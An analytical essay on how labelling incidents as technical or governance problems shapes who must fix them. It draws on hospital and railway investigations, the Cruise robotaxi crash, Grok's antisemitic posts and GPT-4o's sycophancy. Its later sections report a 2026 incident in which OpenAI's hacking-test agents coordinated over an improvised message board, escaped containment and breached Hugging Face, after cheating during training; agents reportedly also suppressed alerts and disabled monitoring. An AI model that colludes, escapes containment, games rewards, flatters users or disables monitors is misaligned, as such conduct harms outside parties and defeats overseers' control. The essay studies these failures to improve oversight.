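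Since the 1990s, the Swedish nuclear industry has used an investigation method based on equal attention to human, technical and organisational factors, as Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) describe in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*. The method is meant to keep an initial category from ruling out the others, though it could waste effort where nearly all failures have the same kind of cause. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (2010), a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that they disagreed about how far the "human factor" is the dominant cause of accidents.

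None of this work gave investigators the same evidence under different headings. The closest thing to such a test is a death at a Swedish university hospital in 2010, which Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, studied. A heart patient moved from one intensive care unit to another because of a shortage of beds, and a nurse found her lifeless during the night. Three bodies with different purposes investigated:

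| Investigator | Time and length | Causes recorded | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 4 months, 14 pages | Four, including a poor handover and staff's limited knowledge of the heart monitor | The hospital's own staff |
| The health regulator | 24 months, 18 pages | None of its own; it reviewed the hospital's investigation | The hospital |
| The national accident investigation authority | 33 months, 81 pages | Four, three of them essentially the same as the hospital's | The health regulator |

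The hospital and the accident authority largely agreed on the causes but gave the work to different parties, because Swedish law allows the accident authority to address recommendations only to regulators. Who had to act therefore depended on the investigator's mandate and very little on the cause.

The three bodies' agreement on causes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hospital finished first and its findings were probably a main source for the other two. All three looked for a defect either in the equipment or in what staff did. The manufacturer found no fault in the monitor, so the investigators concentrated on the staff. Yet employees had reported 17 incidents involving heart monitoring in the same unit between 2006 and 2012, and the monitor's manual had 366 pages. Wrigstad and colleagues think the investigators missed a chance to study how staff and machine worked together.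 Someone who has to label an AI incident "technical" or "governance" could miss the same kind of problem, such as an alert that works as designed but that nobody can interpret in time.

### Weak remedies for different causes

Hospitals often use root cause analysis, a method that traces an incident to its underlying causes and ends in recommendations. Several research teams have graded these recommendations with criteria from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong remedies depend little on people changing their behaviour. One example is software that lets only doctors above a certain rank alter the criteria for an emergency call. Medium remedies change policies or standardise communication, and weak ones rely on training or reminders. The grades are judgements about what is likely to work and do not measure whether patients became safer.

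*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded recommendations from root cause analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) covered Victoria and two other states, and included several kinds of investigation besides root cause analysis. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) studied public hospitals in Hong Kong. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded the recommendations of England's national patient safety investigators, who examine the whole health system.

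| Study | Investigations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 in Victoria, 2010–2015 | 8% (about 90) | 44% (about 500) | 48% (about 545) |
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 in Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 2% (18) | 15% (116) | 82% (626) |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 in three Australian states, 2022–2023 | About 6% (about 80) | 51% (665) | 43% (560) |
| Peerally and colleagues | National investigations in England, published 2021–2022 | 0 | 8% (3) | 92% (36) |

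The Hong Kong grades add up to 760 although there were only 658 recommendations, presumably because some recommendations combined several measures.

Bowditch and colleagues attribute the shortage of strong remedies to the causes that investigators recorded, 47% of which concerned the people involved. This would support the second step of the test, but their totals do not match each cause with its remedy. Results from elsewhere also count against their explanation. Kwok and colleagues classed 49% of the root causes in Hong Kong as system factors, yet most of the remedies were weak, and training and education alone made up 61%. The English investigators used methods designed to find causes throughout the health system, but still made no strong recommendations.

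In the Australian sample, 23% of investigations identified no contributing factor, including 10% that also made no recommendation. This implies that about 13% recommended a remedy without recording what it was meant to correct.

*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of earlier research, counts simplified processes as strong or system-focused measures, alongside standardised equipment and changes to buildings, so a strong remedy need not be technical. It finds that fewer than 7% of recommendations are of this kind. Many such measures need money or cooperation from outside the ward, whereas a head of department can simply order more training. The choice of remedy may therefore depend on what the person responsible for it controls.

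*What you find is not always what you fix*, an interview study of Swedish accident investigators, supports this explanation. Investigators described stopping at causes they already knew how to remedy. Some also stopped once they had about five remedies, and some recommended changes that the organisation was already considering. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made their own influence on an accident harder to examine. None of the investigators named poor methods as an obstacle, so a better form might not change much.

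Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), in *Olycksutredning och sedan?* (roughly, "Accident investigation, and then what?"), returned to these interviews and added group discussions with 32 participants. They found that the choice of remedy depended only partly on how important a cause was. People who receive recommendations may resist them because of the cost or because safety is a low priority for them. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a balanced investigation can still have lopsided results if an organisation refuses certain types of remedy. An AI company might accept every proposed software change and reject every proposed delay, even if its investigators had given technical and governance causes equal attention.

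### Which remedies organisations carry out

Grading a recommendation does not show whether anyone acted on it. For *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (2014), Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson asked managers at a Swedish university hospital about 254 recommendations made at least a year earlier.

| Who had to cooperate | Recommendations | Action taken | No action | Not known |
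|---|---|---|---|---|
| One department | 175 | 82 (47%) | 53 | 40 |
| Several departments or hospital management | 72 | 30 (42%) | 26 | 16 |
| Someone outside the hospital | 7 | 1 (14%) | 6 | 0 |

Departments acted on their own remedies only slightly more often than on shared ones. Wrigstad and colleagues stress that 73% of the completed or initiated remedies were within one department, but so were 69% of all the recommendations. Recommendations to outsiders were acted on much less often, though seven are too few for a reliable rate.

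Changes of management may have mattered more. The clinical head had changed in 41 cases, and the new head had looked at the investigation before the researchers asked about it in only 6 of them. A risk register that names a job title instead of a person would still show an owner after such a change, but the new owner might not know about the duty. In 19 of 50 investigations, managers had also made changes that nobody recommended. Anyone who only compared the recorded cause with the recommended remedy would miss these changes.

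On the Swedish railways, an independent board investigates accidents, and a safety authority reports back on the board's recommendations about six months later. Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, classified the replies to 105 recommendations. Railway organisations or the authority had completed 13, begun 45 and planned 28. They had taken no action on the other 19. The recipient considered the remedy outside its role or mandate in 9 of these cases, and irrelevant or unnecessary in the other 10.

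In one incident, railway carriages rolled away because staff who did not know the location had left them unsecured. The board recommended that the safety authority make sure train companies' safety systems could check staff competence. The authority replied that it already examined this. The authority's staff complained to Cedergren that the board sometimes found causes in the work of train crews and then recommended changes to the regulator without showing a connection. A regulator asked to fix its oversight after an AI model fails could raise the same objection, unless the investigation showed what the oversight had missed.

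The organisation expected to carry out a remedy can also change it before publication. England's patient safety investigators consult the national organisations that will receive their recommendations. They told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened some recommendations after recipients called them unachievable. The final recommendations rarely named a responsible person or the resources needed. One investigator spent half their time working out whom to contact in some large organisations. A researcher who saw only the published text might attribute a mild recommendation to a mild diagnosis, when the recipient had helped to determine the wording.

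### What AI incident reports should record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes recording three types of cause for incidents involving AI agents. System factors come from how developers train and build the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. If instructions hidden on a web page cause an agent to send someone's private data to a stranger, a system factor could be poor filtering of the text the agent reads, and the page would be a contextual factor. The developer could improve the filter, and the company using the agent could block the site.

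The proposal draws on an aviation scheme that has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but none of its own three categories is for organisations. It classes giving an agent more access than it needs as a contextual factor. An investigator would also have to ask who granted the access, whether anyone else had to approve it and whether employees had warned against it. Adding an organisational category would make those questions routine.

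Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put an ambiguous factor in whichever category best helps them find a remedy. This makes sense for preventing the next incident, but it means the remedy an analyst has in mind can determine the category.

They also identify the technical evidence that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, because companies do not have to provide it. Testing whether a label affects the remedy would require organisational records as well:

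| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| First category, who chose it and when | Whether the category came before the cause and the owner |
| Approvals, staffing and earlier warnings | Whether the organisation contributed to the incident |
| Remedies rejected, with reasons | Whether cost or lack of authority ruled out a better remedy |
| Named owner, budget and deadline | Who received the work and the means to do it |
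| Progress after six and twelve months | Whether anyone carried out the remedy |

The AI Incident Database has no separate field for any of these, although news stories may mention some of them. Companies would probably refuse to publish budgets and employees' names, but they could give them in confidence to a regulator or research group that published only totals.

Even complete records would not show what an investigator would have found if the incident had been filed under a different heading. For some incidents, two teams could receive the same logs, documents and interviews, one with a form that begins with questions about the model and the other with a form that begins with questions about the organisation. The later investigators in Sweden probably built on earlier findings, so the two teams should work separately and not see each other's drafts.

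## Three post-mortems that drew the line differently

A post-mortem sometimes records what incident databases leave out, such as who had to repair the system. The post-mortems of three well-known failures from 2023 to 2025 draw the boundary between technical and organisational causes differently. The failures were a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, a chatbot that praised Adolf Hitler, and a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

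These cases are well known partly because the companies explained themselves in public, so they can't show how often a label changes who has to act. They also can't isolate the label's effect, because none of the failures happened again under a different label with everything else the same. But one case is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that every failure has one kind of cause and one owner.

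### Two reviews of the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked too late, hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

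Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for paid rides.

Exponent traced the dragging to the software that classifies collisions. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, and the software wrongly located her beside the car. It therefore directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. Exponent found no broken part or software malfunction that could have contributed. The technical cause was a design that could not handle this kind of crash.

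Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging on poor leadership, weak coordination and hostility towards regulators, and concluded that "there was no captain of the ship". More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met its main regulators on 3 October. The staff at those meetings planned to play a video and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It had made a paralegal mainly responsible for these reports, with little oversight from its lawyers.

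### A recall for the software, fines for the silence

Several authorities and the company itself then acted on different parts of the event:

| Date | Who acted | Grounds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | Suspension of driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Cruise, in a recall filed with NHTSA | Cars might pull over after a crash when they should stay still | Software update for 950 driving systems |
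| By January 2024 | Cruise | Its response to the crash | Departures of senior managers; a new post of chief safety officer |
| June 2024 | CPUC | 15 days of withholding information | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million penalty; a corrective plan and regular safety reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | A false record meant to influence an investigation | $500,000 fine; a safety compliance programme |

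The three financial penalties total just over $2.1 million, all for what Cruise failed to disclose. The CPUC set its penalty at $7,500 for each of the 15 days it lacked the full details, so the severity of the woman's injuries did not affect the amount.

The departures also followed from the company's conduct. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and nine executives lost their jobs, which Cruise attributed, in the case of the nine, to its "deficient response" to the crash. The nine included leaders from safety and systems as well as legal and government affairs, so the consequences extended beyond people with governance jobs.

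Not every authority separated the two failures. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists both the performance of the vehicles and the misrepresentation of safety information as grounds for the suspension, which halted Cruise's driverless business in the state. The statement does not indicate whether either ground would have been enough alone.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 also combined technical and governance remedies. It penalised Cruise for incomplete paperwork, but it also required reports every 90 days on software updates, traffic violations and the measures Cruise used to judge whether its cars were safe. Engineers would have to supply much of that information. The order left open a separate investigation of the driving system. Cruise also added missing details to four reports on other, less serious crashes, which suggests that its reporting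 problem went beyond a single crash.

Federal prosecutors later took a harsher view of the incomplete report. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, partly because employees had tried to play the full video, but the charge concerned the written report. Under Quinn Emanuel's description, the remedy was training and better leadership. The criminal charge brought in prosecutors, who can revive the case if Cruise breaks its agreement with them within three years.

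### The work that neither review covered

In its report, Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars and of Cruise's operations to people with engineering expertise. Exponent had that expertise but excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its own report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, noted that neither report covered safety engineering or operational safety, and used details from both to examine those two topics.

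Remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. They could see and hear what was happening, but the car had started moving without waiting for them. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco discovered the dragging from the data early the next morning. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

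*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved. That rule needs software to hold the car still, staff to answer quickly, and managers who accept that a stationary car will block traffic. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged the opposite design. Cruise's software update would have kept the car still in this crash, but Cruise would still need to make someone responsible for calling an ambulance.

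Some labels for the crash's severity did affect what Cruise's staff did that night. The remote assistants had described the crash as a "minor collision", and the response team gave it the lower of two ratings. About two hours after the crash, Cruise raised the rating, opened a "war room" and alerted more employees. The chief executive called the crash an "edge case", which Koopman says served to justify keeping the rest of the fleet on the road. The chief executive may have chosen the phrase because he already wanted to keep the fleet running.

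Cruise and General Motors were both clients of the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, observes that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about General Motors' discussions. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, said in its *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) that neither report was an accurate or complete account. Labelling a failure organisational can therefore still leave out part of the organisation, especially if that part is paying for the review.

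General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so the corrected software had little opportunity to repeat the failure. The absence of a second dragging is therefore weak evidence that the remedies worked.

### Grok: an employee in May, a code path in July

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X. In May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to respond. As Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised more checks on what employees could modify. xAI also published Grok's prompts.

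Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an "update to a code path upstream" of the chatbot. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and stressed that it was independent of the underlying language model, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The remedies were technical too. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI removed outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

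| 2025 | xAI's explanation | Announced remedy |
|---|---|---|
| May | Someone changed the prompt without authorisation | Further checks on employees; publication of prompts |
| 7–8 July | An update to code upstream of the chatbot | Removal of old code; restructured system; publication of the new prompt |
| Mid-July | Grok searched the web for its own surname and opinions | Changes to the prompt |

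In May and early July, the kind of remedy matched the kind of cause. But someone also had to write and release the July update, so xAI could have asked who approved it and whether the checks promised in May applied. If those checks covered only edits to the prompt, a change elsewhere in the code could alter Grok's behaviour without triggering them. Calling the cause a code path makes these questions easy to miss. Nissenbaum similarly argued that developers use "bugs" to avoid responsibility.

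xAI had also made an apparently deliberate change. Over the weekend before the antisemitic posts, it told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). If this instruction contributed to the posts, part of the cause was an editorial decision, which fixing the code would not address.

Musk's explanations differed from the company's. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, the day of xAI's apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's answers through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level, as Maginative quotes him. He may have meant Grok's political answers in general rather than the posts of 8 July. The three explanations are compatible and all technical, but each suggests work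 for different people: those who make the model resist manipulation, those who maintain the software around it, and those who select its training data.

The problems returned quickly. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, so whatever it did then failed to prevent another in May (The Decoder, 2025). After the July repair, Grok 4 sometimes searched the web when users asked for its surname, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. When users asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI said it had "tweaked the prompts" in response (Willison, 2025). This fault had a different mechanism from the one a week earlier, so the code repair may have worked, but it left other technical causes that could produce the same offensive name.

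Turkey restricted access to Grok in July because the chatbot had insulted its president. The authorities were responding to the content and did not need to decide whether a person or a piece of code had caused the insults.

### GPT-4o: a flattering model and a "wrong call"

OpenAI published two explanations of the same failure within four days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

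In its first account, of 29 April, OpenAI said GPT-4o had become sycophantic because the company put too much emphasis on users' short-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes the passage. OpenAI's own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists remedies such as better training techniques, new system prompts and more guardrails, most of which were work for people who build models.

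OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and explains the training problem in more detail. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

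The second account also covers the decision to release the update. Automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems. It released the update because the users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

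OpenAI then promised to change its review rules:

| Subject | Before the update | Promised on 2 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and deception | Tests mainly tracked progress | Formal grounds for blocking a release |
| Personality and reliability | A less formal review than for safety risks | Formal grounds for blocking a release |
| Sycophancy | No specific test before release | Tests within the release process |
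| Expert testers' impressions | OpenAI could release despite their doubts if other results were good | Can block a release even if user trials look good |
| Trials with outside users | Small comparisons between versions | In some cases, an additional trial for volunteers |

OpenAI's old categories affected which problems could stop a release. Its blocking safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, so a model that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad decision could pass them. Both kinds of problem are technical, but the second became a reason to stop a release only under the new rules. OpenAI did not specify who would weigh a tester's unease against good user ratings, and so who would decide whether to block a release.

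OpenAI made these promises a week after the update, too early to show that it would keep them. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is consistent with treating behaviour as a reason to block a release, but that decision may have come from the company's framework for catastrophic risks rather than from the lessons of GPT-4o.

### Which explanation fits each case

Each case offers some support for all three explanations of a match between label and owner:

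| Case | Label determines owner | Owner chooses label | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Quinn Emanuel treated disclosure as a regulatory task and wanted lawyers to lead it | Cruise hired the reviewers | The law has separate duties for vehicle defects and crash reports |
| Grok | xAI checked employees after blaming a person, and repaired code after blaming code | xAI wrote both explanations and was launching a new model in July | The incidents may have had different causes |
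| GPT-4o | OpenAI changed its release rules after naming the release decision as a cause | OpenAI wrote both accounts | Further investigation and public criticism may have changed both the account and the remedy |

For Cruise, the third factor is the most convincing. Its engineers, not its lawyers, could correct the collision software, and the duty to file complete crash reports existed before anyone classified the failure. Quinn Emanuel similarly wanted lawyers and government affairs staff to take over disclosure from the engineer who had played the video because they had the training. But it also recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every crash report. The same event was therefore labelled both technical and governance, and responsibility for fixing it was shared.

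The Grok statements could equally well reflect an honest diagnosis or a convenient choice of label, since xAI had an obvious reason to defend its language model in the week of a launch. Records showing who approved the July update, and what investigators considered before they settled on the code path as the cause, would help establish which explanation is right.

Self-protection explains less of OpenAI's second account, because a company that wanted only to avoid blame could have discussed just the reward signals. OpenAI also admitted that it had released the model despite its testers' doubts, which gave critics a decision to object to as well as a training error. The admission gave OpenAI a reason to change who could stop the next release, although it may have decided on that change before it wrote the account.

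## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI changed its rules on what could stop a release. A year later, its staff had to decide when to stop an internal test of AI agents' hacking ability. In July 2026, the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Staff had noticed warning signs as early as late May.

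On 26 August OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on the incident and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both give dates for what staff noticed and did, so readers can compare how staff classified a warning with what happened next. But OpenAI wrote both accounts afterwards and did not publish the staff's own messages or incident records.

### The warnings before the break-in

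The agents in the test were supposed to work separately. Instead they left messages for one another on an internal service, which OpenAI calls a message board. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the message board |
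| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The internal service had failed, and there were signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff opened a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | – | Hacking tests resumed |
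| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials taken by the agents matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

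The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff advised that the test could continue. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, it was asking as a possible victim itself.

The model behind most of the attack was in training while the message board was active. If the team that noticed the messages in May had raised an alarm, researchers might have changed what the model was learning as well as the test. By July, the model had already learned the behaviour, though staff could still contain or retrain it.

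### Did the category block escalation?

The response on 5 July is the best evidence that the label affected who fixed the problem. Staff opened a security incident, and the security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also deleted the agents' messages, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

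Alignment specialists, who work on making models pursue the goals people intend, might have asked why agents built to work alone were cooperating. OpenAI later found that some agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, which then reinforced the behaviour, so rebuilding the service could not remove it. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

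The leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about the message board or recognise why communication between agents mattered. They might have chosen the same repairs however the risk was labelled. They mainly lacked information, so a better label would have helped only if it had brought in someone who had that information.

The on-call staff on 27 June knew about the message board. They traced the alert to the hacking test but advised against stopping the test, apparently because they didn't think the problem was serious enough. The setting may have influenced them. OpenAI had told the models to hack, so signs of hacking would have looked less alarming than in a test of spreadsheet skills, for example.

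The alert on 19 July also came from a cybersecurity tool, and this time staff began stopping the tests the same day, so the security label did not prevent them from acting. They may have responded differently because the incident was more severe. Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that day, which gave them far more reach than control of a single service.

The way OpenAI detected the problem may explain both how it was labelled and who was responsible for fixing it. The alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from a tool that looks for suspicious activity on computers and networks. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it had not applied them to these tests. If one of those monitors had raised the alarm, alignment researchers might have received the alert and called the problem misalignment. This is a version of the third-factor explanation, in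 which the detection method determines who hears of a problem first and what they call it.

Classifying the incident as a security problem probably narrowed the repairs in July, but the evidence that it blocked escalation is weak. Missing information and a high threshold for stopping a test explain more of what happened.

Several facts could change that judgement. OpenAI has not disclosed which team noticed the messages in May, whether it told anyone, or how it classified them. It also has not explained what standard the on-call staff applied on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether any alignment researcher saw the security incident before then. The category would be much more to blame if the May team reported the messages and someone set the report aside as a research matter, and less to blame if a manager kept the test running to meet a deadline.

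### How OpenAI sorted its lessons

OpenAI's technical report has separate chapters called "Lessons for Security" and "Lessons for Alignment". The security lessons are that models are becoming more capable attackers, that criminals may use groups of agents, and that companies need several independent controls. The alignment lessons concern cheating in tests, persistence, communication between agents, and the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products but had left out of these tests.

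That last lesson could as easily have gone under governance, because somebody decided where the safeguards would apply. The report has no chapter of governance lessons. OpenAI explains that the report focuses on technical lessons and that the company is still separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents.

The report's action plan changes how OpenAI responds to incidents. The report therefore presents governance mainly as a remedy, with little about the failure it is meant to correct. Some of the Australian hospital investigations went further, recommending remedies without recording any cause. Clearer rules on whom to tell would help if the May team did not know where to report the messages, but much less if the team knew and saw nothing worth reporting.

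OpenAI also admits more fault in its post than in the technical report published the same day. According to the report, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; according to the post, they "should have". The post also names weak response and escalation as contributing causes. These are organisational causes, and the report's two chapters of lessons leave them out.

The table lists the main remedies from both accounts. The third column classifies each remedy by its content, whatever heading OpenAI put it under.

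| Remedy | OpenAI's heading | Label by content | Owner named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of test environments and less internet access | Security | Technical | None |
| Regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own research systems | Security | Technical | Existing security and red-team processes, for the first assessments |
| Tools that can halt tests across the company | Security, and again under monitoring | Technical | "Responders" |
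| Wider monitoring of models' chains of thought | Monitoring | Technical | None |
| A pause when staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Monitoring | Governance | Safety, security and research teams |
| Training models to stop safely when a task is impossible | Alignment | Technical | None |
| Thresholds for intervening in a training run | Alignment | Governance | None |
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | Incident response | Governance | None |
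| A list of teams that must join the response | Incident response | Governance | Still to be specified; will include security and safety staff |
| Rules on who can pause, isolate or restart a test | Incident response | Governance | Still to be specified |

Two of the five governance remedies are outside the section on incident response. One of them, the 30-minute rule, is the plan's most precise commitment about staff, but it is listed under chain-of-thought monitoring. Anyone who divided a budget by OpenAI's headings might fund the monitoring software and overlook the staff who have to answer its alerts at night.

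Few of the remedies have a named owner under either label, so the plan doesn't show whether technical work went to engineers and governance work to managers. OpenAI may well have assigned owners internally. It does name two reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but reviewing a remedy is different from having to carry it out. Three days after disclosing the incident, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

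In response to the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company, which was preparing to go public, had announced a slower pace of development. OpenAI has not published how it divided staff or money among the four parts of its plan, so it is unclear whether the plan's headings affected the budget.

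Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to do more than make its own repairs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Who can stop or restart a test

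Under the new monitoring system, software checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a detection. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and whoever responds may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

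Under both targets, a test could run for up to about an hour after the software finds a problem. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring a test with a severe alert to stop unless staff can show that there is no need to stop it. The rule would probably have required a pause in June, because responders had confirmed that agents were misusing an internal service.

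However, the rule depends on what counts as a false positive. In a test of hacking ability, one engineer might call an alert false because the test is meant to produce hacking, while another might call it genuine because the agent is attacking something outside its task. OpenAI's planned severity levels could settle this if they list the behaviours that always require a pause. The list is supposed to include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, which covers what staff saw in June.

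A pause rule also depends on the software raising an alert and the alert reaching someone. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar one. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

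Restarting a test is a separate decision from intervening in one, and in July the restart did more harm. Staff intervened on 5 July, but testing resumed two days later with the agents' habits unchanged, which led to the break-in. OpenAI promises to clarify who approves a restart, but it did not name that person or group in its August accounts. If the security team can approve a restart alone, it may again check only that the service is secure. Requiring an alignment researcher's approval as well would make someone ask whether the model has changed.

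### Security failure or alignment failure

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel urged his field to keep it in perspective. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026), he accepted that AI was making real advances in hacking but warned that, because the world is complex, they may not play out as people expect.

The incident can reasonably be called an ordinary security failure. A test environment for hackers, whether people or software, should contain them even if they try to get out. OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that familiar precautions such as least privilege and isolation remain vital. On this view, the engineers who build the environment are responsible for most of the work.

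The opposing argument is that OpenAI has treated a deep problem with its models as a set of ordinary faults to patch one at a time. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But impossible tasks were common in this test. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI admits that it cannot easily ensure every task in a large training run is solvable, and it wants its models to be persistent, so two of the three conditions are likely to recur.

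OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during training, and that some of it had earned rewards. If the training taught the model to look for ways around obstacles, a stronger environment would contain that tendency without removing it. The people who design the training would have to remove it.

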